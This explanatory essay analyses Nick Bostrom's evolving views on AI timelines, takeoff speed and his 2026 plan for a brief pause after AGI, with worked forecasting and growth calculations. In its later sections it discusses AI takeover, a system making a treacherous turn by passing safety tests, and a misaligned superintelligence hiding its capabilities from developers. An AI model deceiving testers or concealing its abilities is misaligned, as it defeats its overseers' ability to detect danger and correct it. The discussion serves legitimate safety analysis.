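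Another remark from the same walk along the Oxford towpaths suggests longer timelines. When the interviewer asked how Bostrom squared his work with being the father of an eight-year-old, he replied that the timescales were uncertain and that "maybe it won't happen, you know, in his lifetime". A child of eight in 2022 could easily live into the 2090s. The answer was casual, and "it" covers a range of radical changes, but Bostrom evidently still took very late dates seriously. In 2014 he had likewise complained that the experts he polled put too little probability on them.

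In this interview he also said of conscious AI that "it is not clear that we are that far away". He was not giving a timeline for superintelligence, since a system might be conscious but no cleverer than a mouse. He could therefore worry about how AIs are treated long before he expected any to surpass people.

### One or two years, in November 2023

Eight months after GPT-4's release, Read asked Bostrom how close the world was to "the singularity or AGI that does actually supersede any human control over it". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the human-level AI of Bostrom's book.) He told her that there was "no obvious clear barrier" that would necessarily prevent systems from reaching this level "next year or the year after", but added that this did not make it the most likely scenario.

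Quotations can easily omit the second half of Bostrom's answer, and without it he seems to predict superintelligence by 2025. But he was describing a lack of knowledge about where further scaling would lead.

He made a stronger claim at about the same time, in an interview with a speakers' agency that European Business Magazine later published as *AI Will Kill 90% of Humans by 2045 Unless We Act Now*. The timescales "still remain uncertain", he said, "but now with a non-trivial probability of just a few years". This goes further than saying that he knew of no obstacle, and the word "now" implies that he would not have assigned such a probability earlier. However, he wasn't talking only about superintelligence. He had been listing several emerging problems, including criminals using language models to make biological weapons and AI systems taking over, and the weapons problem could become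 urgent well before an AI takeover did.

### What "not ruled out" leaves open

Someone who says that an event cannot be ruled out within two years is claiming only that its probability in that period is above zero. A person can know that and still have very little idea of the median, the date by which it is 50% likely to have happened.

Ann and Ben are two hypothetical forecasters at the end of 2023. Ann thinks superintelligence has a 15% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already, and Ben thinks the chance is 2%. If h is the yearly chance, the probability of arrival within t years is 1 − (1 − h)^t. The median is the t at which this probability reaches one half, which is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h).

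| | Ann (15% a year) | Ben (2% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 2 years | 28% | 4% |
| Arrival within 3 years | 39% | 6% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 80% | 18% |
| No arrival by the end of 2100 | under 0.001% | 21% |
| Median | 4.3 years, in 2028 | 34 years, in 2058 |

Both could sincerely have given Read Bostrom's answer, because neither can rule out arrival within two years and neither thinks it the most likely outcome. Yet their medians are thirty years apart. The phrase "a non-trivial probability of just a few years" also fits both, since most people would call a 6% chance of something that might end humanity non-trivial.

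Waiting doesn't do much to settle the matter either. Two years without superintelligence had a probability of 72% on Ann's view and 96% on Ben's, so somebody who began by thinking the two equally credible should lower the probability of Ann's view only from 50% to 43%. Bostrom's answer to Read was therefore not a failed prediction when 2025 ended without superintelligence, and that outcome is only weak evidence of which kind of forecast lay behind his answer.

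His other remarks are more informative. In July 2022 he said that superintelligence might not come within a small boy's lifetime, which is consistent with Ben's numbers but practically impossible on Ann's. If the remark reflected what he believed, his forecast then had a long tail much more like Ben's. He could still have thought an early arrival fairly likely, because real forecasts don't have to follow one constant rate. His views may also have changed a lot by November 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

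A complete forecast would also include the probability that superintelligence never comes, which Bostrom thinks is above zero. He told Read that a permanent ban on AI still seemed unlikely, but less unlikely than a year before. If Ann and Ben each set aside a 10% chance for "never" and spread the other 90% as before, Ann's median moves about nine months later and Ben's almost six years later. So even if Bostrom had said how soon he expected superintelligence if nobody stops it, his overall median could be noticeably later.

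### From possible to expected

In his remarks from 2025 and 2026, Bostrom gave no more numbers than he had earlier, but he had begun to say what he expected as well as what he could not rule out.

In an interview with the London Standard that Al-Sibai reported on September 9, 2025, Bostrom said of the advance of AI in general, "It's all happening now." He said the world seemed to be on track towards AGI, without saying when it would get there. Al-Sibai also wrote that Bostrom considers AGI inevitable, but Bostrom's own words were less definite. When the Standard asked about his old comparison with climate change, he answered that there is "always the possibility" that civilization destroys itself in some other way before it can try its luck with superintelligence.

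By the spring of 2026, the range under discussion was very short. *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (Thompson, 2026), a podcast episode from May 13, includes a segment of about two minutes titled "Timeline predictions: Next year vs. next five years". The title is the producers' summary, so it isn't evidence that Bostrom picked either option or thought five years was the outer limit. It does show how much the discussion had changed, because when Bostrom's book came out, an interviewer would have had little reason to ask about next year.

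The strongest evidence is the sentence on Bostrom's homepage where he writes that "the world is quickening" and that superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". The page is undated, so he may have written the line some time before August 2026. But he wrote it himself and could revise it at leisure, which makes it better evidence than a spoken answer. "Presumably" expresses an expectation. Ann would have chosen these words, but Ben, who would still have put his median more than thirty years away in August 2026, would hardly have done so.

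Bostrom's use of "superintelligence" there also matters, because the remark to the London Standard was about AGI. A person could expect AGI soon and still think that superintelligence was a generation further on. If superintelligence is not far off, human-level AI must be at least as close, and a takeoff of several decades between them would be hard to reconcile with the sentence.

It is less clear how many years "not very far off" covers, particularly because Bostrom also writes about cosmic timescales. Other wording on the page suggests a short period. Beside the entry for his 2014 book, he writes that humanity "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips" instead of preparing, and that it is unclear whether people can get into shape in time. He would have less reason to worry about that if he expected another thirty years.

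Taken together, Bostrom's statements most naturally suggest that he once spread his probability widely over this century and beyond, with a median after 2033, and now expects superintelligence fairly soon. The size of the shift is unknown. Even the line on his homepage is strictly compatible with his 2008 estimate of less than 50% by 2033, because somebody who expected superintelligence in 2036 could endorse both. Unlike some forecasters, Bostrom doesn't publish a probability for every year and revise it in public, so nobody can check how well calibrated he has been. His reticence fits what he wrote in 2014, that nobody can predict the date with any precision.

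### Old recordings and borrowed dates

Bostrom's views have changed so much that a misdated remark can mislead as badly as a misquotation, and the piece in European Business Magazine has both problems. According to its headline, Bostrom says that AI will kill 90% of humans by 2045 unless people act now. In the interview itself, he makes no such prediction and mentions no death toll or year. He lists AI "taking over or posing a threat to the human species" as one of the risks that people have discussed, including in his own book. He also mentions a global AI summit taking place in Britain "right now, as we speak". The British government held that summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, so his answers date from about the same time as the UnHerd interview.

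Big Think released an episode with Bostrom in November 2025 and described him as director of the Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed in April 2024. Somebody may have copied an old biography, or the episode may have been recorded more than a year and a half before its release. Until the recording date is known, the episode is not reliable evidence of what Bostrom thought in late 2025.

Hosts sometimes say when they recorded an interview. Lex Fridman told listeners at the start of a conversation with Bostrom that they had recorded it before the coronavirus pandemic. In other cases, a passing reference is enough to date the conversation. Bostrom mentioned on Young and Profiting that OpenAI had just released its programming agent Codex, which places that interview in late May 2025. His opinions in it would still date from then if the episode were re-released later.

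A smaller problem in Al-Sibai's article is an ambiguous pronoun in its summary of the 2019 interview. According to the summary, Bostrom said that AI is a bigger threat than climate change and that "it" won't be the biggest change of the century. A hurried reader will take "it" to mean AI, which reverses the point. In Business Insider, the sentence was about climate change.

Other people's estimates have also been attributed to Bostrom. In 2025 the writer Alex republished a 2014 magazine profile of him with a new introduction, which describes "Bostrom's timelines" as reassuringly distant. The profile says that, according to experts Bostrom surveyed, human-level AI could well arrive within fifty to sixty years. That range ends in 2074, close to the 2075 date by which the combined sample gave a 90% chance of human-level AI. The experts' best guess was earlier, with a 50% chance by 2040, 26 years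 after the profile was published.

The new introduction then compares the fifty to sixty years with the five or six that it attributes to AI pioneers such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and concludes that the horizon has shrunk to about a tenth of its earlier length. Part of that drop comes from comparing a date by which experts were nearly sure with a date that somebody thinks likely. Measured from the experts' median, the drop would be from 26 years to five or six. That is still large, but it compares the views of two different groups, and neither figure came from Bostrom.

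*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* includes a column of probabilities from the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, under the heading "Bostrom affirms AGI". For this question, the organizers would count AGI as having arrived when Bostrom said it had. The forecasters were estimating when he would say so, and he supplied none of the probabilities himself.

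## The case that Bostrom still expects a fast takeoff

The evidence on what Bostrom now thinks about takeoff speed is a handful of remarks from 2020 onward. In some he says only that very rapid change is possible, in one he calls it likely, and in one he describes a discontinuity. His shorter timelines don't show what he thinks about speed, because when AI will reach human level and how fast it will improve after that are separate predictions. He still holds his 2014 view if he thinks that going from human level to superintelligence will probably take no more than several years.

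### The 2020 interview with Lex Fridman

Bostrom's clearest statement on takeoff speed comes from a conversation with Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcast host, released in March 2020. They mostly discussed the simulation argument and spent about 18 minutes on superintelligence, according to Fridman's episode outline. Fridman said that, to someone who builds machine learning systems, general intelligence seemed to need a lot more work. He asked for Bostrom's intuition about whether there might be a sudden phase shift instead of a gradual process.

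Bostrom began by saying, "We don't know how explosive it will be." He then said an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress becomes "extremely rapid", seemed "fairly likely" to him at some point. He expected it to happen roughly when machines match people in core cognitive abilities, though he added that the idea of human equivalence starts to break down on close inspection.

Here he is saying that an explosion is likely, not just possible. He was much less definite about how long it would last, wondering aloud whether it had to happen "overnight, literally, or a few years" without choosing between them. In the terms of his book, the first would be a fast takeoff and the second a moderate one, so he gave Fridman about the same range as in 2014. He also didn't mention a jump above the earlier trend, and smooth growth that keeps accelerating would fit his description just as well.

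Bostrom guessed that he gave the explosion somewhat more probability than the average AI researcher did. That could still be a low probability. In polls from 2012 and 2013, the most-cited authors gave only a 5% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years. If researchers' views had not changed, somebody who put the chance at 15% would be well above the average. Bostrom's words "fairly likely" are therefore better evidence of how strongly he held the view than his comparison with other researchers.

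Fridman asked whether it was obvious that progress would continue past human level. Bostrom said it was about as obvious as anything can be when nobody has built such a system and smart people disagree. He thought it very unlikely that there would be "a ceiling at or near human cognitive capacity". He offered this as his own impression, though he had mentioned some supporting evidence earlier in the interview.

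Part of the argument concerned physics. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler, later a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, studied what people could make if they could place atoms exactly where they wanted. According to Bostrom, Drexler described a crude computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform at a million times the level of a human brain. Nobody can build it yet, and Drexler did not claim that it was the best possible design. Bostrom uses it as a lower bound on what mature technology could do, which would put the limit far above the brain.

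Bostrom also told Fridman that current systems have very uneven abilities. Google's search engine is far better than any person at retrieving text but cannot do most other things. If general AI develops this unevenly, many of its abilities will already be well above human level by the time its weakest important ability reaches it. The machine would never be simply equal to a person, and there would be no obvious reason for its progress to pause at human level.

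They also discussed AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned board games by playing against itself. In 2017, about four hours of training took it from random moves, through the whole range of human chess ability, to beating one of the strongest existing chess programs. Chess is an easy case, because the rules are fixed and every game ends with a clear result. DeepMind also used thousands of specialized chips and a design that had taken people years to develop. The result supports Bostrom's view of the ceiling, but it is weak evidence about how long a machine would take to cross the human range in everything else.

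The lack of a ceiling at human level does not by itself make the takeoff fast, because a machine could pass that level without a pause and still need forty years to become superintelligent.

### One missing insight

Bostrom's argument for a discontinuity dates from his 2014 book, which described a case in which it would be extremely easy to improve the algorithms of an AI that had just reached human level. In this scenario, programmers have nearly everything they need for human-level AI but lack one key insight for a long time. When somebody finally has it, the AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level."

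He also explained why such a jump might come without warning. Researchers trying to emulate a human brain would probably emulate an insect's first, and could use that success to estimate how much work remained. AI might have no comparable milestone. The field could look lost until an unexpected breakthrough showed that only a few steps remained.

Bostrom returned to this idea in a 2025 interview with Adam Ford. He said superintelligence could come within "a year or two" if a lab found one key insight that everyone had missed. The lab would not need to wait for new data centers or collect more text, because it would suddenly make much better use of the computing power and data it already had.

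This version avoids the objection that a sensible project would have used up the available text and cheap hardware long before its AI reached human level. AI companies have indeed trained their models on most of the useful text on the internet, but a better learner might get much more out of the same text. A child of about thirteen has heard or read something like 100 million words, while a large language model trains on trillions. This comparison somewhat understates the model's efficiency, because the model learns far more facts than any child and doesn't start with a brain shaped by evolution. Still, a gap that large suggests that today's training methods miss much of what could be learned from the data.

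A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* anticipated this defense in 2014, suggesting that the right algorithm might be so different from applying lots of machine learning and hardware that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does. The commenter also noted that this answer explains why the resources have gone unused by assuming a sudden jump in the ability to use them, and that the jump then needs an explanation.

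A rough calculation shows how far an insight might advance a lab. Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of Bostrom's appearance on *The Joe Rogan Experience* that July, reports him saying that AI computing power grows by about 240% a year, which means it multiplies by 3.4. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 3.8 years, so a lab that discovered how to get a hundred times as much out of every chip would gain 3.8 years of growth at once. A thousandfold improvement would give it 5.6 years. Whether that would be enough for superintelligence depends on how far the lab's models still had to go and how much extra computing power improves their capabilities.

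The scenario requires the improvement to come in one large step. If researchers instead find a series of tricks that each improve efficiency by 20%, they need 26 of them for a hundredfold gain, and progress is steep but fairly smooth. The other necessary components also have to be in place already. If AI still lacks both a good way to learn from experience and a good long-term memory, solving one problem may help only a little until somebody solves the other.

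The insight must also work on existing chips and take effect quickly. If the lab has to spend four months training a new model from scratch, the gain won't come overnight, though the result could still be far above the old trend.

This also requires thousands of well-paid researchers to have overlooked the idea. That is most plausible if the idea helps only at enormous scale, where few people can afford to test it. If it also helped small models, graduate students would probably notice the partial gains and the large labs would copy them.

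Another commenter in the same thread objected more generally that a late insight could conceivably complete a big project suddenly, but that this seems to happen rarely, and one could tell the same story about any technology. The history of language models partly supports this. The transformer was a major insight, but when Google researchers introduced it in 2017, it improved only modestly on the best earlier translation systems. Its larger effects came over several years, as companies built bigger models and trained them on more text.

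A sudden jump is more plausible in AI than in most technologies, which helps Bostrom's case. Somebody who invents a much better battery has to build factories before many people can use it, whereas a company can run a better learning algorithm at once in existing data centers that cost billions of dollars. The larger those data centers grow, the more a single insight could change in a short time. But this doesn't show that an insight large enough to cause such a jump exists.

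Bostrom told Ford what could happen if a lab found such an insight, without saying how likely that was. His "year or two" was an estimate of how soon superintelligence might arrive rather than how long the takeoff would last. But AI had not reached human level in his sense by 2025, so if superintelligence had followed within two years, the entire takeoff would have had to happen in that time.

The remark shows that Bostrom still considered the most abrupt scenario in his book possible after more than a decade of mostly gradual progress, but not that he expected it. In 2014, too, he presented the missing insight only as one of several situations in which recalcitrance could be very low.

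### An economy that doubles every few months

Bostrom has also spoken of scenarios in which "maybe the economy would be doubling every few months". He said this in *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*, a September 2024 podcast episode from the BCG Henderson Institute about his book *Deep Utopia*.

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. If it doubled every three months, it would be 16 times as large after one year and a thousand times as large after two and a half. At 3% a year, the same thousandfold growth would take more than two centuries.

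Growth like this is possible in principle if machines can make more machines. People take about two decades to raise and educate, so an economy that depends on human labor can't double its workforce in three months. But anyone with a spare computer can copy an AI worker in minutes. If AI-run factories could also build a complete new set of factories, robots, power plants and computers in three months, total output could double in that time.

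Bostrom's "every few months" was not a new or unusually extreme idea for him, since he had cited an even shorter doubling time in his 2014 book. Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another transition of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. This extrapolates from only two transitions, and Hanson's population and income figures for prehistory are necessarily rough.

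Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, chief economist of the consulting firm BCG, hosted the BCG episode. He is skeptical of such stories about AI and thinks technology's effects on the economy have long lagged behind expectations. Electricity is a standard example of the delay. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but American factories did not get most of the productivity gains until the 1920s. Owners first had to replace the single large engine that drove a whole building with small motors on each machine, and then rearrange the work around them.

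Bostrom can accept this history and still expect a fast takeoff. He told Fridman that people may overhype AI in the near term and underhype it in the long term, and that one can consistently think current systems are overrated and AI's ultimate potential is enormous. In his book, he acknowledged that building new chip factories normally takes several years, but he expected this delay to shrink radically once superintelligence had transformed manufacturing.

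This answer works better for the period after the takeoff than for the takeoff itself. A superintelligence might well design factories that can be built in weeks. An AI only slightly better than people can't rely on such factories yet, so if it needs many more chips to improve further, it has to wait for human builders and suppliers. In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace mentions a similar objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that faster thinking can't speed up progress very much because progress soon has to wait for slower processes.

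Carlsson-Szlezak's point about adoption is less of a problem for a fast takeoff if better algorithms matter most. An AI company could improve its models inside its own data centers while hospitals, banks and builders were still deciding whether to buy an older version. Economic statistics might show very little until late in the takeoff.

Rapid economic growth also doesn't prove that the takeoff was fast. The economy could start doubling every few months after AI had taken forty years to go from human level to superintelligence. Bostrom spoke of "scenarios" and said "maybe", so the remark shows only that he considers explosive growth possible. In a related prediction, he told Fridman that civilization might come close to the limits of possible technology "fairly shortly" after creating superintelligence, but this is also about what follows the takeoff.

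### Recursive self-improvement

In 2014, Bostrom could describe AI that improves AI only as a future possibility. Thompson's May 2026 podcast episode with him includes a segment of almost three minutes called "Recursive self-improvement: Are we there yet?", followed by one on the physical limits of intelligence. The producers wrote that title, so it doesn't show what Bostrom thinks, and he could believe that recursive self-improvement has begun without expecting a fast takeoff.

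Tools have long helped to improve themselves without causing an explosion. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so they will develop the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is very weak. It becomes powerful only around the crossover, when the product does most of the work of improving itself.

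Grace also reconstructed the two assumptions that Bostrom's argument needs. The first is that either the crossover is close to human level or progress is already explosive before it. The second, which Grace did not find stated in the chapter, is that recalcitrance does not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence. Evidence that AI systems are doing more and more AI research would support the first assumption, but it would not show how hard the later improvements will be.

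Shortform's summary of the *Rogan* episode is slightly more informative about Bostrom's recent view. According to it, he and Rogan agreed that superintelligence could emerge within a few years and possibly set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable versions of themselves. The summary paraphrases two people at once and reverses the order in Bostrom's book, where the explosion produces superintelligence. At most, it is evidence that in July 2026 he still considered an explosion possible.

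How fast the loop could run depends partly on how long each cycle takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, calls this the generation time. The paper shows mathematically that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it remains finite at every date.

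The equation dI/dt = I²/k, a simplified form of the runaway case in Bostrom's book, can easily be changed so that improvement comes in steps. Let k again be one year. Suppose that each AI has a fixed capability, I, and spends T years designing its successor, whose capability is I + I² × T. If the first AI has a capability of 1 and each generation takes three months, the first successor has a capability of 1.25 and the second 1.64.

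| Length of a generation | Capability after one year | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (continuous improvement) | Infinite | Just under 1 year |
| 1 month | 6.9 | 17 months |
| 3 months | 3.7 | 2 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 years |

With one-year generations, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. All four cases are moderate takeoffs in Bostrom's sense, and the last three would give people at least some time to notice what was happening. All four also keep the very favorable assumption that the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter.

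These figures fit the slower end of what Bostrom told Fridman, an explosion lasting "a few years", much better than the faster end. Training a large model now takes weeks or months, and while that remains true, a loop that works by training successors can't finish overnight. It could go faster if an AI improved itself without a new training run, for example by writing better software tools for itself or changing its own network directly. Otherwise, an overnight takeoff would need something like the single missing insight that Bostrom described to Ford, which he has called possible but has never called likely.

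## The case that Bostrom has softened the 2014 scenario

In the most dramatic version of the 2014 scenario, one project's AI goes from human level to superintelligence before anyone outside can react, and its goals then decide the future. In 2026 Bostrom published a plan in which several companies are within months of each other, and the leader recognizes that it has built AGI and holds it back for a while to make it safer. This plan would be of little use in a takeoff of hours, so it is the best evidence that he now has a slower, gentler transition in mind.

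### Several developers, a few months apart

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the benefits of building superintelligence soon against the chance that it kills everyone. He writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead amounts to "a small number of months". He also imagines American and Chinese projects being equally advanced just before dangerous systems arrive, which would leave neither much room to pause alone.

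In a footnote he adds that superintelligence may have no single moment of launch and might instead come through "a more continuous and distributed process of incremental advances" as companies release systems and the economy absorbs them. "Distributed" supports the softer reading more than "continuous" does, because smooth growth inside one company could still leave that company in control, while advances spread over many companies make it harder for any one of them to determine the outcome. But Bostrom raises this only as a possibility, and he then models a single launch instead.

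His 2025 proposal for "open global investment" also drops the picture of one secret project. One or more companies with shareholders around the world would build AGI under rules set by governments. He thought this more practical than a state program like the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI comes soon. But the proposal is about who should own and supervise the work, and it would allow a single company to finish far ahead of the rest.

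A close race today does not rule out a decisive strategic advantage, because even a short lead can become decisive if growth keeps accelerating. Under the runaway growth equation from the 2014 argument, dI/dt = I²/k, with k set to one year, a project three months ahead of an identical rival reaches a capability of 1,000 when the rival is at about 4. A lead of a few months matters much less if the takeoff lasts decades.

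In 2026, Bostrom still treats a lone winner as one possible scenario among several, though the paper gives no probability for it. In another footnote, he worries that the people in charge of an AI might postpone its release forever. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about cases with "a single dominant actor" or an international body that controls the timing.

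### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Bostrom wrote the paper partly in answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. He replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies anyway, since about 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have.

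In the paper, Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if the only aim is to benefit people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. This excludes future generations, a striking restriction for a philosopher who made his name arguing that extinction is so bad largely because of the future lives it would prevent. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the simulation argument and the moral status of digital minds.

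In his simplest calculation, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If it is never launched, he estimates that the average living person has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If it is launched, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years.

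If the launch has probability x of killing everyone at once, launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. The two are equal when x = 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At any lower risk, launching increases life expectancy. At a 50% risk, for example, it gives 700 expected years.

Nearly all of this comes from assuming that superintelligence would cure aging. If it added only 20 years to the 40 remaining, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67%.

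### How long to wait

The 97% figure comes from comparing building superintelligence with never building it, and few people who want a pause want superintelligence never to exist. The rest of the paper is about delay. During a delay, safety researchers make a catastrophe less likely, but some people die whom superintelligence might have helped. The model gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. The real death rate today is about 0.8%, since most people are far from old age, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

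Let P be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened now, and suppose that safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. Let m₀ be the assumed yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Expected years of life are highest if the launch takes place when

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The rule balances two quantities. Waiting lowers the risk by rP a year. It also exposes each person to a 2.5% yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. At first the reduction in risk is usually worth more. As P falls, each further year of work removes less of it, until the deaths outweigh the gain. (The m₁ in the numerator is a small correction for the value of the waiting time itself.)

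These are the results of the formula when the risk starts at 50%:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately | 50% |
| 5% | After 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best time to wait is longest when the pace of safety progress is between negligible and very fast. If safety work achieves almost nothing, people may as well take the gamble while they are alive to benefit from it, and if progress is very fast, the work is soon finished. Bostrom finds this pattern across a wide range of starting risks, with most of the best delays under ten years. Long waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is fairly slow.

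The right-hand column is harder to accept than the middle one because, with a 10% yearly reduction, the best launch date for people now alive still carries a nearly one-in-five chance of killing them all.

Bostrom then adds refinements, which move the dates without changing the general picture. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and allowing for that caution lengthens the wait again. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally shortens it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch.

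### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety work to go much faster once AGI exists, not at the steady rate assumed so far, and the plan depends on this. In what he calls Phase 1, before developers have AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Phase 2 begins when an AGI is technically ready to deploy. Researchers can then examine the actual system, run it under restrictions, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

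The burst fades as researchers use up the easy ideas. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, progress at roughly the pace of Phase 1 for several years, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

An example with invented rates shows how this changes the best delay. Suppose that the risk falls at a yearly rate of 90% for the first three months after AGI arrives, 50% for the next twelve, and 10% from then on. Applying the simple launch rule to each stage gives these pauses:

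| Risk when AGI arrives | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 2.8% |
| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% |
| 50% | 15 months | 14% |
| 80% | About 3 years | 19% |

With a 50% starting risk, the windfall cuts the best wait from 9.4 years to 15 months and leaves less risk at the end. Bostrom works through eight scenarios with all his refinements, and when the windfall is large, the best pause is often months or a few years.

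In many of his scenarios, somebody who could control the length of Phase 1 would do best to shorten it, because reaching AGI sooner brings forward the period in which safety work achieves most. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Another reason to keep the pause brief is that systems close to AGI might help people make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a war.

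The windfall is plausible, since engineers learn things from a finished aircraft that they could not learn from drawings. But its size is a guess and depends on how AI develops. If AGI is the latest in a long series of similar models, researchers will already have learned most of what they can from its predecessor, which was nearly as capable. A large windfall therefore requires a sizable gap between AGI and the system before it. Bostrom leans toward such a gap when he writes that the exact algorithms behind AGI remain unknown during Phase 1. So the part of the paper that seems to make takeoff least alarming is most convincing if progress comes partly in jumps.

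In a more elaborate version, he adds testing. Nobody knows how likely the new AGI is to cause catastrophe, and there are seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk of causing catastrophe. By the first test, the average risk is down to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The developer therefore has no fixed launch date and waits longer if the results are bad.

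This is the paper's clearest example of correcting mistakes along the way. In 2023 Bostrom told UnHerd that people might have to get the steering of AI right on the first try. In the paper, they get repeated attempts on a system that has not yet been released. But the calculation assumes that dangerous systems fail the test more often than safe ones, and a system capable of the treacherous turn Bostrom described would pass however dangerous it was. If every dangerous system did that, a pass would leave the estimate at 40%.

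### Who would do the pausing

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer spends some or all of its lead on safety and resumes once a competitor catches up. Such a pause doesn't require anyone to set up a regulator, and it can't easily become permanent. This reverses the role of the lead in the 2014 scenario, where it might let a project take over the world. A leader that pauses for the whole of its lead gives up that chance.

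The weakness is how short the leads are. In the example above, a developer facing a 50% risk should pause for 15 months, but if its lead is only three months, it has to launch while the risk is still 28% or lose first place. The developer could persuade its competitor to stop as well, and Bostrom thinks a clear enough danger might convince the competitor. The United States and China might also agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centers are idle.

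He is warier of a government moratorium or an international ban, because work might move to military programs or to less careful countries, and a temporary halt might become permanent. Pausing too early could also make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good.

He seems to have held the same view in July 2026. According to Shortform's summary of his conversation with Joe Rogan, Bostrom said that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, but doubted that voluntary pauses were feasible under commercial and national pressure. He thought a pause was plausible only if it was short, well timed and observed by everyone, and he had little confidence that it would happen.

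### Whether a fast takeoff leaves time for a pause

The plan requires a stage when developers can tell they have AGI, the system is good enough to produce the windfall, and they can still hold it back for months. That stage might seem too short to use in a takeoff of hours or days.

The conflict is less direct than it looks. In Bostrom's 2014 formula, a system improves only if something puts effort into improving it, and a pause withholds that effort. An AI that would become superintelligent in a day if its developers set it to work on itself could stay at the same level for a year if they didn't. His classes of takeoff describe how long the improvement takes while it is under way, not whether anyone could stop it partway.

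Stopping does require noticing in time. Under the I²/k rule with k at one year, a system that has doubled its capability is six months from the point where growth becomes infinite. At 100 times its starting capability, it is less than four days away. If k is one day, the project has twelve hours left after the first doubling and about 14 minutes at 100 times the starting capability. Even then, a developer might manage to stop if it had a rule about when to stop and a monitor that enforced it, but it would not have time to hold a meeting first.

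In 2025, Bostrom still described a single missing insight as possible. That scenario is worse for the plan, because developers would never have a roughly human-level AGI to study and would have to contain a superintelligence from the start. Bostrom does write that a late pause might involve "a fully implemented system" that its developers have not yet scaled up or released widely, but studying such a system is much more dangerous than studying a roughly human-level one.

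Recognition could also fail because the system hides what it can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that people like him would know if anyone had "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, replies that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its intelligence. He does not direct the argument at Bostrom's pause, but it applies there too, because the pause can't start on time if nobody knows that Phase 2 has begun.

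Even a well-run pause stops only one project. If the takeoff is fast and a rival is three months behind, a leader that pauses for four months may let the rival reach superintelligence first. In a slow takeoff, the leader would lose a little market share by making the same mistake.

Bostrom does not address any of this in the paper. His models include death rates, discount rates and rates of safety progress, but not the speed of takeoff. He declines to define AGI and superintelligence precisely because, he says, his argument does not depend on where the line between them falls. That is fair for the break-even calculation but much less convincing for the staged plan, in which developers pause after reaching AGI and before full superintelligence. The plan needs a different kind of defense if the two are a day apart than if they are three years apart.

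Bostrom comes closest to the subject in a list of ways that a pause could backfire. If AI development stops while chips and algorithms keep improving, he writes, the end of the pause could bring "explosive advances" that are riskier than steady progress would have been. So the paper that looks most like a retreat from the explosive takeoff still includes the possibility of one, caused by the same overhang he blamed in 2014. This risk is also why he wants any pause to be short and late.

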